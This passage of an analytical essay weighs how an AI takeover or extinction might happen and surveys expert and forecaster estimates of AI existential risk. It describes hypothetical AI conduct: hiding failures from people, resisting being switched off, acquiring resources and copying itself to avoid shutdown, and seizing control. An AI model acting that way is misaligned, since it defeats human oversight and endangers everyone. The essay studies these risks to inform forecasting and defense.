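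Mowshowitz expects people to argue about the AI until it is too late, because by then it would be making money for many of them and would have no central core to switch off. Walsh, in the article where he ranks his five scenarios, expects more resistance and points to the growing opposition to data centres, according to CNA, though companies are still building them. Ordinary plans take time, and a long plan has more chances to fail, which is a serious problem for an AI that needs its failures to go unnoticed. Mowshowitz's answer implies that the AI could survive being noticed. His case therefore depends more on a guess about politics than on how intelligent the AI is, and people could easily resist more or less than he expects.

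### The case without hidden routes

Most reasons for worrying about AI would remain even if nobody could ever show that there are routes to extinction that people cannot find. Axios names two broad paths to catastrophe that experts worry about: people turning AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. The first doesn't need a plan that people couldn't understand. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* ranks war as the biggest threat of this kind, because its potential harm is severe and the pathways to it are clear. Business Today notes that AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and power systems could kill people without any superintelligence.

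The case for a permanent loss of control also holds up fairly well without hidden routes. *AI 2027*, Karnofsky, Mowshowitz and Ricón all reach that outcome by steps that people can follow, and the strongest objections concern whether the AI would have the access and the time. Extinction is harder to reach without hidden routes. RAND found that killing everyone by known means would be very difficult, and in most of the ordinary plans extinction comes only after the AI already runs the world. Survival would then depend on the AI's goals. A hostile AI would have all the time it needed to kill everyone, while an indifferent one might or might not leave room for some people to live.

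If a superhuman AI had to rely on ordinary plans, that would most weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty of extinction, because defenders can prepare for ordinary plans, unlike hidden routes. Ricón argues that the odds of an AI beating humanity aren't fixed, and that secure data centres and better screening of DNA orders would shift them in our favour.

Ivan Vendrov, who reviewed Ricón's draft, compared this to dealing with unsafe self-driving cars by building taller barriers along the motorway. He thought making the AI itself safer would cost far less. He is probably right about the cost, but his advice applies before anyone has built a hostile system, and people would need the barriers once one exists.

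## What forecasters and researchers estimate

Studying a scenario step by step takes months, and is impossible for a plan that no one has described. Asking well-informed people for a probability is quicker. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions about world events).

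Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

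| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A tenth of humanity is about 830 million people, so these figures include disasters far short of extinction. They exclude a takeover that leaves nearly everyone alive. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100, so these experts attribute most of the danger to AI.

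The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* estimates the likelihood of catastrophes, which could be far smaller than extinction, such as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Over three anonymous rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks, reading one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI acquiring dangerous capabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so these figures are little help in judging the risk of extinction.

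The best-known survey is by AI Impacts, which ran its latest round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. It asked researchers how likely future progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the responses. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more, which leads Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, to conclude that the field can't agree on anything.

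The median doubled from 5% to 10% in the 14 months after October 2023, but worry may have grown by less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from one to the next when a few of them change their minds. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. In 2024, the share was 51% for all the wordings together.

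The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. In the 2024 survey, the median date by which machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the date by which every occupation could be automated was 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its question about extinction. When another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. Both surveys' results could be right, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

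Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question to 241 AI models and got a median of 10%, the same as the researchers' figure. The middle 90% of the models' answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for researchers in 2023. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have published, including these surveys, so they shouldn't be counted as 241 more experts.

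### Worried and sceptical forecasters

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The experts' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3%, and the superforecasters' was roughly a tenth of that. Individual forecasts differed far more than the two medians did, ranging from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th, according to a comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*.

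The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them debate at length. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

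An existential catastrophe here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that was permanent but left billions of people alive in a rich economy wouldn't count. Some people who fear a takeover would therefore give a much higher figure for it than for a catastrophe under this definition.

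The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

The groups disagreed about the longer run. The worried group gave a median date of 2045 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics gave 2450. The institute found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other or that they expected very different things before 2030.

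Over a thousand years, though, the two groups' estimates were close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. These outcomes are broader than an existential catastrophe, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. But both groups saw a substantial long-term risk, and much of their disagreement seems to be about how soon AI could do serious damage.

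### Individual figures

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates ranging from below 0.01% (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95%, Karnofsky's is 50%, Christiano's is 46%, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's is 20%, Amodei's is 10–25% and Buterin's is 10%. More recently, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

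These people often estimate different things. Christiano's 46%, for example, was the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. At the time, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, puts the risk at 10–20%. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, he told the BBC in September that a 10% chance within a decade, close to Hubinger's figure, didn't seem unreasonable. But he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reports.

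### A question that nobody asked

None of these surveys, panels or debates included a separate question about unforeseen methods. The MIT experts rated 24 named risks, and Kauk's models chose from four named causes. After the debate between worried and sceptical forecasters, the organisers wished they had asked about capabilities like those of a superintelligence, but even that question would have covered what an AI could do in general, not whether people could foresee its methods.

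Nobody can work out from these figures what researchers think a hostile superintelligence could do, because each figure also includes the chance that somebody builds one. Two researchers who both answer 10% may therefore disagree almost completely about such a system's abilities. A more useful survey would ask people to assume that a hostile superintelligence exists, estimate the chance that it causes extinction, and then estimate how much of that chance comes from methods that nobody has described.

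### Who answers

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports that 59 people attending a summit on existential security in February 2026 gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event gave a median between 40% and 60%. People who go to such events are presumably already more worried than most. The 2022 tournament may have had a milder form of this bias, since 42% of its experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction from AI seriously, compared with only 9% of its superforecasters.

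AI Impacts tried to avoid response bias by paying participants and sending invitations that didn't mention risk, but with a 10% response rate the results could still be quite biased. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up 51% of those who replied but about 34% of those invited, which is still a third of the people who publish at the leading venues.

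Grace, who leads the survey, gives better evidence against such a bias in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023, researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, so committed worriers didn't produce that median. But this also makes the figure look less like expert judgment, because people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer as people who had studied it. Grace says the figures should count only as rough estimates.

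Even a survey that everyone answered would be biased by people's choice of career. Those who expect AI to become powerful are more likely to work on it, while some who think it too dangerous will stay away. AI Impacts also probably reached too few people at the leading companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its sample. It isn't clear whether these effects raise or lower the median.

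### What an error about capability means for harm

Superforecasters have a record that others can check, but their recent forecasts about AI have been poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

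Some forecasts were far off. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a human expert. All three groups gave medians of 3 to 4 hours, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Todd says AI had already reached three hours in April.

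These misses are closer to one large mistake than to a dozen separate ones. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Anyone who expected it to slow down again would have been wrong about mathematics, coding and revenue at once.

Forecasters who were wrong about AI's capabilities are not necessarily as wrong about its harms. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Someone can be wrong by 28 years about AI's progress in mathematics and still have a good sense of how slowly factories, laboratories and governments change. Todd's findings barely affect a sceptic's low estimate of extinction risk if that estimate rests on how hard it would be to kill everyone.

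Forecasts of how soon superintelligence will arrive matter a great deal to a sceptic who was counting on slow progress. Suppose Carol thinks there is a 5% chance of superintelligence this century and a 10% chance that it would then cause extinction. Dan puts these chances at 80% and 0.6%. Both therefore estimate the overall risk at about 0.5%. If recent progress persuades both of them that superintelligence is 95% likely, Carol's estimate rises to 9.5%, while Dan's rises only to about 0.6%.

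The institute's panel gives a less extreme version of the same calculation. If the slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities, an expert who gave rapid progress a 10% chance would put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2.8%, and one who gave it a 90% chance would put the risk at 9.2%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt.

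The sceptics in the structured debate seem at least partly like Carol. They expected people to remain the main force in the world until 2450, and saw much more danger over a thousand years than before 2100. If AI is developing much faster than they assumed, some of that later danger could fall within this century, and their estimate of 0.12% would be too low. But if they thought AI would need robots or a long series of experiments to do harm, faster progress in mathematics would bring the danger forward by less.

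Superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress. In spring 2026, their median date for AI that can handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. If they still give extinction a low probability, they were probably already more like Dan.
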